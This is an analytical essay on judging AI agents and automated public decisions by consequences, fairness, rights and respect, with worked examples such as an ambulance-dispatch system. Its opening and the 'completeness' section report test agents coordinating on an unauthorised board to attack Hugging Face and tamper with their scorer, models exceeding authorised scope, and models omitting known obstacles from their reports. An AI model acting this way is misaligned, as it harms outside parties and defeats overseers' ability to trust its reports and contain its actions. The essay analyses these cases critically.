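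According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate test environments exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

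On this evidence, the attack on Hugging Face was a side effect of trying to get a high score. Mondal and Bhardwaj note that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its action, which weakens the evidence. But a score for each agent's task would have left out the harm to Hugging Face, whatever the motive.

The investigators looked almost entirely at one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how far the break-in went. A utilitarian can therefore learn from their report how the agents behaved, but not how much harm they did.

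### Code that nobody uses

An agent can also follow every rule, harm no one and still produce little of value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Together, they had these effects:

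| Output | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers did not calculate the effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. It is better to compare the 30% with the 140% rise in commits from the other two kinds of tool.

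The researchers think the gains shrink because people still have to review, test and release the code. More code is a poor substitute for this work. Their model combines the two using a formula that economists call a CES production function. With the researchers' estimate of how easily code can replace human work (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25) and, for simplicity, equal weights, the formula is

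output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code, H is the human work that goes into the next stage, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to 1.24. If A grows without limit, output approaches 1.26, so an agent that wrote unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 26%, unless people also did more reviewing or better tools did some of it for them.

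Even released software may not reach anyone. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in the new apps' total use during their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it isn't a randomised trial. Releases and downloads are also imperfect measures of welfare. A small program used in ten hospitals could do more good than a popular game, and developers may gain free time if they finish the same work sooner. The study still gives a strong reason not to estimate the benefit of AI coding tools from the amount of code they produce, but it doesn't show that the tools are worth little.

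More recent figures from the AI company Anthropic show a similar gap. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods, and the first comes from informal polls and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Higher benchmark scores also don't by themselves make anyone better off.

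### Utility as a change in capability

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what an AI system does for its users instead of what it produces. They define "utility" as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal because she used the system:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a list of measurements, such as how good someone's decisions are and how much she remembers. The "before" term can be her ability before she started using the system, or her ability without it at the same later date.

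This choice can reverse the result. Suppose a trainee caseworker decides 60 of 100 test claims correctly. After a year of working with an agent, she gets 85 right with its help and 50 without it. Her unaided score has changed by 50 − 60 = −10. But the agent's help is now worth 85 − 50 = +35, compared with +25 if she had kept her skills. By the second measure, the agent looks more useful as she loses ability.

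Mondal and Bhardwaj attribute the gap between test scores and real benefit to three failures. "Proxy displacement" means relying on a poor proxy, such as using health care costs to measure medical need. "Temporal collapse" means mistaking short-term performance for lasting ability. "Distributional concealment" occurs when a good average hides harm to particular groups.

They illustrate the last problem with an imaginary coding assistant for a company's 5,000 engineers. The seller reports that it does well on 89% of coding tests and that engineers finish tasks 32% faster. A fuller evaluation gives a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. If these groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the staff, the average is

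0.7 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.17

The assistant looks like a success, although it makes three engineers in ten less capable.

The paper argues for a position and doesn't test it. It uses selected cases of failure, and gives their number as 28 in one place and 25 in another. These cases can show that such failures happen in several fields, but not how common they are or how many deployments went well.

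Capability and welfare also differ. A claimant whose money arrives a month early is better off even if she hasn't learned anything, and an engineer who becomes faster at a job she hates may be no better off. The definition works best for systems that help a user do something. When an agent acts by itself, much of the benefit and harm may fall on people who never used it, and the evaluation will include them only if someone lists them.

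### Whether a score can be complete

Utilitarians have a good reply to these examples. They judge an agent by its consequences, not by the number of tasks it completes, so their standard already counts the damage from software that only seems to work, the harm to Hugging Face and the effort wasted on apps that nobody opens. If a score leaves these out, the evaluator should add them.

This reply successfully defends the standard. But developers can't train an agent to pursue "everything that matters" without turning it into something they can measure, and they have to do this before the agent acts.

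Mondal and Bhardwaj want organisations to register the affected groups, the outcomes and the comparison before they deploy a system. An organisation that did this could not switch to a more flattering measure later, and it would probably think of obvious risks, such as the loss of skills, in advance. They answer the objection that such evaluations cost too much by saying that failed deployments cost more, which is a good reply for the harms that an evaluation would have caught.

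Other items are added to the list only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, built in response to the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

This is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measurement. But if a company ran 300 such trials without a violation, the rule of three would still allow a true rate as high as 1%, or up to 100 violations in 10,000 similar tasks. A model can also pass this test but fail in another way. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its later GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. An evaluator who relies on an agent's reports could overlook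 even the harms on her list.

A gap in the score also matters more as agents get better at searching. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a gap, and any such plan gets the highest score. An agent that compares n plans and picks the one with the highest score will exploit a gap with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

The probability is 1% for 10 plans and 63% for 1,000. Suppose developers then close nine tenths of the gaps, so that only one plan in 10,000 exploits one. The probability falls to about 10% for an agent that compares 1,000 plans, but it is still 63% for an agent that compares 10,000. In this example, a tenfold improvement in the list only offsets a tenfold increase in the number of plans compared. If agents share what they find, as they did in July, they can all exploit a gap that one of them discovers.

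Mondal and Bhardwaj call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. They agree that harder and better-designed tests are worth having, but argue that making a test harder doesn't make it measure the right thing.

Adding penalties for cheating helps only if the scorer detects enough of it. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a solution and loses 9 if the scorer catches it cheating. The task is impossible to solve honestly. If d is the chance of detection, the expected score from cheating is

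(1 − d) × 1 − d × 9 = 1 − 10d

Cheating therefore benefits an agent on average whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. The penalty discourages cheating, but it also gives the agent a reason to hide it. The July agents wrongly expected the scorer to fail them for obvious cheating, and worked together on ways to make it look legitimate.

Developers can restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to list every harm. For example, they can let it act only on certain computers and require it to ask before doing anything else. Such a rule covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Utilitarians can support it because an agent doesn't have to make decisions using the standard by which it is judged. The rule still needs technical enforcement, since the agents in July found ways to communicate and act outside their separate environments.

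Restrictions also prevent some useful work. Suppose a rule reduces the benefit of each task by 2 units and prevents a disaster that would do 50,000 units of harm. If the disaster would otherwise happen once in 10,000 tasks, the rule loses 20,000 units of benefit for every 50,000 units of harm it prevents. If the disaster would happen once in 100,000 tasks, the rule loses 200,000 units to prevent the same harm, and people are better off without it. For a new agent, nobody may know which rate is closer to the truth.

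Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase with the control that users give up, so nobody should develop agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They review products and research but do not measure how much harm each level of autonomy causes. They also accept that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much help an agent can give. A utilitarian would need to know the size of both effects before accepting a general ban on such agents.

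The case for restricting an agent is strongest when the harms it could cause are hardest to list in full. An agent that sorts copies of files on a computer with no internet connection can do little damage, so checking the sorted files covers nearly everything that matters. An agent that can send messages, spend money or reach other people's computers can cause many more kinds of harm, and checking its finished work will miss most of them.

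## Adding up gains and losses across people

Even a complete list of an AI system's benefits and harms isn't enough to decide whether people should accept it, because some people may get the benefits while others suffer the harms. Suppose an ambulance service has a single fleet, and dispatchers decide which emergency call gets the next ambulance. The service covers 900,000 people who speak the majority language and 100,000 who speak another. Each year, 90 people in the larger group and 10 in the smaller one die because an ambulance arrives late, so the risk is the same in both groups.

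An autonomous system could take over the dispatching. It ranks calls by urgency far better than the dispatchers do, but it often misunderstands callers who speak the minority language.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year with dispatchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Deaths a year with the system | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Risk per 100,000 with dispatchers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
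| Risk per 100,000 with the system | 2.2 | 20 | 4 |

The system saves 70 lives in the larger group and costs 10 in the smaller one. If a death in the smaller group has weight w and a death in the larger group has weight 1, the benefit is

70 − 10w

The system has the better total unless w, the weight of a death in the smaller group relative to one in the larger group, is more than seven. Unlike the weights for misses and false alarms, w compares the same loss to different people. Assuming that each death causes about the same loss of welfare, a utilitarian sets w at 1 and so clearly prefers the system.

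### The separateness of persons

The philosopher John Rawls thought it was a mistake to add up gains and losses across people at all. A person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that people most naturally arrive at utilitarianism by applying this reasoning to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were her own and balances them against each other. This treats many people as one. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In the ambulance case, the benefit to the seventy who live does not compensate the ten additional people who die.

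Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He denies that there is any "social entity" that sacrifices something for its own good (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022). A student who skips a party to study for an exam gains from the better mark, but when one person sacrifices something for others, only the others gain.

Utilitarians reply that they never assumed society was a person. A passage in *fairness*, a web page of quotations, calls Rawls's objection hard to understand. It gives the example of choosing whether to relieve moderate pain in five patients or severe pain in one. Utilitarians hold that one should help the five if their interests add up to more. This view assumes only that each person's interests matter, and the seventy people the system would save are also separate persons.

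This reply answers the charge that utilitarians confuse many people with one, but that may not be Rawls's main point. In a Japanese article, *Rawls's Critique of Utilitarianism and the Distinction between Persons*, Ikeda (2010) reads the objection as a demand for justification. He argues that, for Rawls, utilitarianism treats people as containers for satisfaction, whereas common-sense morality lets each person ask for reasons she can accept from her own point of view.

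### Justification to each person

T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory on this demand in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, and many small objections don't add up to a large one. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a football match that many people are watching. Scanlon holds that we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

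The ambulance case is harder because people on both sides may die. One way to compare their objections is by how much the system would change each person's yearly risk of dying. It would raise a minority speaker's risk by 10 in 100,000 and lower a majority speaker's by 7.8 in 100,000. The minority speaker therefore has more to lose from the system than the majority speaker has from keeping the dispatchers, and her risk under the system would also be twice what anyone faces now. On this comparison, the service should reject the system.

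The size of the larger group does not affect this result. If that group had 9 million members with the same individual risks, the system would save 700 lives and cause 10 deaths. It would still fail the comparison, which many people will find hard to accept.

Another way is to compare what people actually suffer. Someone who dies because the system misunderstood her call loses no more than someone who dies because a dispatcher ranked his call too low. Their objections are equally strong, and Scanlon allows the number of people to break such a tie, which here favors the system. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about which comparison is right, so the demand for justification to each person doesn't by itself rule the system out.

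### Rights as limits on the total

A right can exclude an option before anyone adds up the benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick thinks that people have rights before any social contract and that these rights limit institutions as well as individuals. Nozick writes that what people may do to one another limits what they may do through a state. On this view, the service should choose the option with the best total among those that violate nobody's rights. If the system violates the rights of minority speakers, using it would be impermissible even if it saved seven hundred lives instead of seventy.

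But it isn't obvious that the system violates a right of the kind Nozick had in mind. A hospital that killed ten people for their organs to save seventy would be using the ten. The dispatching system would save the same seventy if every minority speaker moved away, so the minority speakers' deaths do nothing for the larger group. A right never to have one's risk raised would also forbid too much, because the service would violate it by moving an ambulance station from one village to another.

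Minority speakers have a better claim if they appeal to a right to equal care from a public service, or to some minimum level of care. The service owes both groups its help, and it would be giving one of them much worse help than the other. (Whether it also fails to respect a caller whom it misunderstands is a separate matter.)

Utilitarians can also support strict rules about rights, because such rules usually produce the most welfare. For example, minority speakers who distrust the system might call too late. If this led to more than 60 additional deaths, more people would die in total than with the dispatchers, and utilitarians would have reason to reject the system. Rawls objects that rights then become no more than a "socially useful illusion". The minority's protection would depend on how many people happened to stop trusting the service.

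### Three defences of the system

A defender of the system may argue that everyone gains from it, if we judge it in advance. Someone who didn't know which group she belonged to would expect the system to cut her risk from 10 to 4 in 100,000, so she would have a good reason to accept it. Rawls allows for this sort of argument. He asks which principles people would choose without knowing their place in society, and he grants that they might choose some form of utilitarianism, though he argues that they would not.

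This defence fails in the ambulance case because people know which language they speak, so minority speakers know that their risk will double. The defence would work if the system led to 36 deaths in the larger group and 4 in the smaller one. The total would still be 40, but everyone's risk would fall to 4 in 100,000. A few people whom the dispatchers would have saved would die, but nobody could have identified them beforehand.

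The defender could instead look at many policies together. Minority speakers might lose from the dispatching system but gain more from a new hospital program. This is a fair reply if gains and losses even out for each group. But if every program in the region learned mainly from majority speakers, the same people could lose each time.

A second defence is that the winners can compensate the losers. Suppose people would accept $500 a year for an additional risk of 10 in 100,000 and would pay at the same rate to reduce their risk. The smaller group would then need $50 million a year in compensation, and the larger group would value its reduction in risk at $350 million a year. The larger group could pay that compensation and still be better off.

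Compensation can make up for a loss only if somebody actually pays it. Even then, a minority-language speaker who thinks $500 is too little can't refuse the system, and those who die can't be compensated. The service would do better to spend the money on interpreters who take the calls that the system doesn't understand. If this brings the smaller group's deaths back down to 10, there is no longer a loss to compensate.

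The third defence is that people also die if the service rejects the system. The service could test the system on a year of recorded calls and identify some of the patients it would have reached in time. Their families could ask why the service kept the dispatchers, just as the families of minority speakers could ask why it replaced the dispatchers.

This defence works against anyone who thinks rejecting the system is harmless. Someone who believes causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one may still prefer the dispatchers. That distinction matters less here than in the organ case, because people in both groups die after the service fails to reach them in time. It could still support a weight somewhat above 1, but a weight above 7 needs more explanation.

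### Priority to the worse off

Some consequentialists keep the sum but give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. Its formula is

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

The function f rises with each person's welfare, but ever more slowly. If f is the square root, raising someone's welfare from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else's from 9 to 16.

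We can apply the same idea to the ambulance case by counting high risks more heavily:

badness = average of rᵃ

Here r is a person's yearly risk per 100,000, and a sets how much priority the people at greatest risk receive. With a at 1, this is the ordinary sum. With a at 2, doubling someone's risk makes it four times as bad, and the two options score

- Dispatchers: 10² = 100
- System: 0.9 × 2.22² + 0.1 × 20² = 44.4

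The system is still clearly better. It is worse only if a is above about 3.3, the value at which doubling someone's risk makes that risk about ten times as bad. Giving moderate priority to people at high risk is therefore not enough to reject the system.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, describe two extremes among weighted sums. A "Benthamite" sum gives everyone the same weight, and a "Rawlsian" one gives all the weight to whoever is worst off. Applied to risks, the Rawlsian sum rules out the system because the highest risk rises from 10 to 20. It would do so even if nobody in the larger group died waiting for an ambulance.

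Prioritarians also have to decide whether to give priority to people at high risk or to people whose lives go badly. Someone who dies at 40 loses about as much whichever language they spoke, so a prioritarian who looks only at how lives turn out may have no reason to give extra weight to the deaths of minority-language speakers. That would change if those speakers also tend to be poorer or less healthy, and if they were mostly wealthy foreigners, the prioritarian would have a reason to give their deaths less weight.

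### Minimum standards for each group

A service could also set a limit that no group's risk may exceed, and choose the option with the fewest deaths among those that meet it. If the limit is today's risk of 10 in 100,000, the system exceeds it, but the service can look for other ways to use the system. Suppose the service pays for the interpreters out of the ambulance budget, so that deaths in the larger group rise from 20 to 40 while deaths in the smaller group fall from 20 to 10.

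| Option | Deaths, larger group | Deaths, smaller group | Total | Badness with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| System alone | 20 | 20 | 40 | 44.4 |
| System with interpreters | 40 | 10 | 50 | 27.8 |

The system with interpreters is better under the minimum standard, and also when people at high risk get moderate priority. The system alone is still better under the ordinary sum, because ten fewer people die with it. But for the interpreters to be worth having, a death in the smaller group now has to count only twice as much as one in the larger group, rather than seven times as much.

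A strict limit can also cause too much harm. If meeting it caused 500 deaths in the larger group for every one it prevented in the smaller group, few people would insist on it. Once a group is below the limit, the standard requires no further protection for its members, even if one cheap change would save several of them.

The service also has to decide which groups to protect. Almost any change makes some group worse off if the groups are small enough. Small groups are hard to monitor too. In a group of 10,000 people with one expected death a year, chance alone would produce two or more deaths in about one year in four, so a single bad year would be weak evidence about the system.

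A standard can limit either the difference in risk between two groups or the ratio, and a change can shrink the difference while leaving the ratio the same. With the system alone, minority speakers have nine times the risk of death of majority speakers, a difference of 17.8 in 100,000. If better software halved the deaths in both groups, the difference would also halve, but the ratio would still be nine. Moon and Guha apply both measures to scarce public services and find that when an agency ranks people strictly by need, the relative gap between groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as places become scarcer.

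### Fairness judged by its consequences

Machine learning researchers have mostly defined fairness as statistical equality, such as equal error rates for each group. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) argue that this work has paid too little attention to its ethical foundations. They think consequentialism gives strong grounds for criticising the usual definitions, although they count how to add up gains and losses across people among its unsolved problems.

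Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, turned this approach into a method. Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, with a limited budget for driving clients to court. A client who misses court may later go to jail. The office could give rides to the clients whose chance of appearing rises most per dollar spent, but this favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away.

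The researchers estimated the effect from 22,283 past cases, assuming that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one turns up. With a budget of $80,000, the office would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. To let officials weigh this gap against missed court dates, the researchers score each decision rule by

U = average value of the results − Σ λ × |spending per person in the group − spending per person overall|

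The symbol Σ means the formula adds up the gaps for all the groups, and λ sets how much each gap matters. A computer can then find the highest-scoring rule within the budget, usually in seconds.

The researchers asked 136 Americans how they would allocate rides to court in an imaginary county where Black residents live farther from the courthouse than white residents. Most were willing to accept more missed court dates so that more Black clients got rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, who made up half the county, but opinions within each party varied widely.

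The researchers also simulated 2,000 experiments with 1,000 clients each. Methods that used early results to decide whom to help next lost less utility during the experiment than an ordinary randomised trial, and the best two also found a good rule sooner. With one of these two, a mild penalty for unequal spending reduced Vietnamese clients' shortfall from the $5 average per client from $3.36 to $2.21. Because the clients were simulated, the results don't show how much real rides would help.

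The method requires officials to state how much efficiency they will give up for equality. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that fixed rules, such as equal spending or equal error rates, can lead to worse results by the officials' own preferences. This is a good argument against using such a rule as a shortcut, but it won't persuade someone who believes that equal treatment is a right, because she denies that officials may trade it for better attendance.

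Utilitarians can also object that the formula favors equal spending even when it makes no one better off. If one group lives twice as far away, its rides cost twice as much, so equal spending gives it half as many rides per person. The researchers note that officials could choose a different penalty, such as one for unequal results.

In the ambulance case, a penalty for unequal risk can count against the system. Suppose each gap of 1 in 100,000 between a group's risk and the overall risk counts as λ deaths. The system alone has gaps of 1.8 and 16, so it ranks below the dispatchers if λ is above 60 / 17.8, or about 3.4. If λ is above 9, the formula also ranks the system below a version that lets ten more majority speakers die and saves nobody else, only because the two groups' risks are more alike in that version.

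### When a fairness rule helps nobody

Hu and Chen proved that ordinary fairness rules can have a similar effect. They studied programs that give each person a positive or negative decision, such as approving or refusing a loan. Each program is designed to be accurate while keeping a measure of the link between its scores and group membership below a limit ε. A smaller ε makes the rule stricter. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a positive decision, and track how both groups' welfare changes with ε.

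Making the rule stricter never improves the program's fit to its training data. Over some ranges of ε, a stricter rule changes nobody's decision. At certain points, it takes positive decisions away from members of one or both groups without giving anyone a new one. An agency that always prefers the "fairer" program will therefore sometimes choose one that is worse for both groups and for itself. Hu and Chen also found such cases when they compared men and women in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records.

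The result shows that a stricter rule can hurt both groups, but not that it usually does. At other values of ε, a stricter rule may help the disadvantaged group. Hu and Chen also assume that a positive decision is always a benefit, which is doubtful for a loan that the borrower can't repay.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proposes a rule that makes the groups' welfare equal instead. Welfare matters to people, but pursuing equality alone can still do harm. The ambulance service could equalise the two groups' risks by letting 180 majority speakers die each year, which would help nobody. Anyone who uses a fairness rule should therefore compare each group's outcomes with and without it, and reject any version that makes every group worse off.

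### Whether AI should have one exact welfare function

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley thought that no choice of weights would be good enough. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a function that ranks every possible outcome. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of them starts from four plausible conditions:

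- **Quality.** Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** If enough badly off people live alongside a few well-off ones, an equal population of the same size, at a level in between, is at least as good.
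- **Dominance.** Between two equal populations of the same size, the one in which everyone is better off is better.

These conditions contradict each other. Suppose we start with a small, very happy population. Addition allows us to make its members even happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Inequality aversion then allows us to replace this population with one in which everyone is equally well off, with lives barely worth living, and dominance allows us to improve those lives very slightly. The final population must be better than the first, but quality implies that the first is at least as good.

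Eckersley proposes making the system uncertain, either by leaving some comparisons undecided or by giving each possible ranking a probability. He proves that both approaches require a minimum amount of uncertainty. At least two comparisons in the circle must be undecided, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so if rankings are given probabilities, the chances of violating each condition add up to at least 100%. At least one condition must then have a 25% or greater chance of being violated. He also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of their goals will try to disempower others.

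The best answer is that these theorems don't apply to many agency decisions. The ambulance service compares outcomes for the same million people, and a weighted sum can rank its three options without contradiction. Eckersley anticipates this answer and says that small decisions already involve similar conflicts, such as when hospitals weigh length of life against quality of life and fertility. But such a conflict may show only that people disagree about the weights, and consistent weights could still exist.

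The theorems apply to a system whose decisions affect how many people will live. Its designers could still give up one of the four conditions, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so deeply. His worry is reasonable, but his proposal doesn't avoid the choice altogether, because the system still has to do something when it can't rank its options. He suggests that it might ask a person, choose at random, look for a better option or do nothing, and admits that none of these is ideal.

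When people disagree about w, the ambulance service can use a range of weights. If it did nothing instead, it would keep its dispatchers and 100 people would die each year. If reasonable people put w anywhere between 1 and 10, they will disagree about whether the system alone is better than the dispatchers. But the system with interpreters saves 50 lives in the larger group and causes no extra deaths in the smaller one, so it is better than the dispatchers at every weight.

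## Reasons, respect and responsibility

Suppose the ambulance service improves its dispatching system until it understands every caller and fewer people die in both groups. Some people would still object to using it, perhaps because they think that a person in danger deserves another person's attention, that someone refused help deserves reasons she can dispute, or that somebody must answer for a death. Reducing deaths doesn't resolve these objections, which concern how people are treated and who is responsible.

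### Bearing the moral weight

A hospital's AI system refuses a patient a treatment that might save her life. Experts review the case and agree with the refusal. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that the hospital may still have wronged her. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone deserves recognition respect, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect due to people simply because they are human moral agents.
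2. When a doctor or judge makes a decision that will change someone's life, respecting that person means bearing the decision's moral weight. The doctor or judge has to understand what it will do to this particular person and endorse it as her own judgment.
3. AI systems can't do this.
4. So if an AI system makes the decision, the patient doesn't get the respect she deserves, even when the system is right.

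The argument applies even when there is no mistake, so it is not only about finding someone to blame. It is strongest where a relationship already creates duties, such as between doctor and patient. Susienka thinks the public should choose which decisions need a person, and expects these to be mainly decisions about liberty, health and relationships.

Susienka accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But they have no self-consciousness and aren't vulnerable in the way people are. A judge who sends a man to prison for life has some idea of what it would be like to be imprisoned herself. Susienka thinks this ought to trouble the judge, even if the sentence is correct.

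People who hand over their decisions may also lose occasions to question the rules they apply. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her may start to doubt the law, but a program could impose the same sentence ten thousand times without anyone having to consider whether the law is right. Susienka worries that citizens who no longer make such decisions will stop feeling responsible for their society.

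Susienka's supporting claim that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case" is too strong. In the Colorado child protection trial, a child with the highest score was far more likely to enter foster care than a child with the lowest. A social worker who ignored that difference would know less about both children. Doctors also rely on what happened to earlier patients. Susienka's argument doesn't need this claim, because the argument would apply equally to a system that knew everything about the patient.

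### Officials with no time to look

The obvious reply is that many officials don't bear the moral weight of their decisions either. A caseworker who confirms four hundred decisions a day without opening a file doesn't give anyone the attention Susienka describes.

The law professor Aziz Huq makes a version of this reply. *The right to human decision* points out that many governments have endorsed a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers several justifications for a general right of this kind and rejects them all, although Susienka lists him among the right's advocates. Huq points out that people design and train every automated decision system, so the right can only mean that a person must exercise judgment after the machine has classified someone.

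Huq doubts that a human decision is always more dignified than an automated one. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may hear about a claimant's failings, judge her in minutes and perhaps dislike her. The claimant may find an impersonal program less humiliating. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is partly a habit that the next generation may not share.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with him and predicts that people may come to demand machine decisions. One example is eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence for decisions about prison or medical treatment, where people have far more to lose. The article also points out that some claimants now wait years for a decision, which is more relevant to public agencies.

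Susienka can answer that an official who barely looks at a claimant has failed her, and that the remedy is to give officials more time. Turning to AI because people treat each other badly would mean giving up on improving people. Solove and Matsumi (2023) also argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions do not justify handing decisions to machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

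This is a good answer if the agency can hire more staff. If it can't, its claimants won't get a careful official whichever option it chooses, so the lack of one counts against every option, not just the system. An agency can also create the problem by giving officials too little time. Nevada planned to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it, so a person would still formally make every decision, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript.

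The time saved could also let a referee give some claimants more attention. In the three hours that one ruling used to take, a referee could sign eleven drafts and still have about two hours for a twelfth claimant. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how much the other eleven claimants lose.

Accuracy matters to patients too. Suppose doctors make the wrong decision about a treatment in 80 of 1,000 cases and an AI system does so in 50. A patient whom a doctor wrongly refused treatment might gladly have given up the doctor's sympathy for a correct decision. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that people demand more human involvement as the stakes rise, despite evidence that automation works well in many high-stakes fields. Susienka would reply that higher stakes also make recognition more important.

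Susienka accepts that an AI decision may sometimes be the best option overall. She wouldn't stop people from choosing an AI judge, for example if human judges have often treated them unfairly. So she identifies a loss that an evaluator should take seriously, but doesn't show that it always outweighs the benefit of better decisions.

### Reasons that a person can dispute

A benefit office might refuse a tenant's claim and tell her only that her score was 0.31 and the threshold was 0.40. She can't do much with this. If the office instead tells her that it counted March wages from a job, she can send proof that she lost the job in February. To contest a decision, she needs to know which facts the office used and how they led to the refusal. Someone or something must also be able to change the result.

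Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.

Taylor's case shows that contesting a decision is useful in practice because the person affected may know something the system doesn't. Giving reasons may also matter when it doesn't change the decision. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq quotes, calls it "a way of showing respect for the subject." An office that refuses to explain its decision fails to treat the claimant as someone who can argue back.

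Huq doubts both points. He notes that the state often acts without giving reasons, such as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a program's designers had reasons for choosing its data and rules, and that these reasons are harder to manipulate afterwards than a judge's. The designers' reasons may justify the program in general, but they don't answer Taylor's complaint that the information about her was wrong.

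Huq's better argument is that human review can introduce new errors. After 2005, when the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers found that predictions became less accurate when officers overrode a risk tool. The sentencing evidence is weaker, because some of these differences reflect values rather than mistakes, and Huq grants that a disparity isn't automatically a fault.

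Limiting review to people who lose their case doesn't solve the problem. Huq imagines a group of "Elizabeth Taylors," whom the system correctly refused but who appeal anyway, and some of them will fool the reviewer. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them by mistake. Of the people it wrongly refused, 300 appeal, and the reviewer accepts 240 of those appeals. Another 950 people appeal although the refusal was correct, and the reviewer accepts 285 of them. The number of errors after the appeals is

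500 − 240 + 285 = 545

The appeals cut wrongful refusals from 500 to 260 but add 285 wrongful payments, so the total number of errors rises by 45. That total treats a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful payment. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the total loss falls from 500 × 3 = 1,500 to 260 × 3 + 285 = 1,065. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the appeals are worthwhile whenever a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.2 times (285 / 240) as bad as a wrongful payment.

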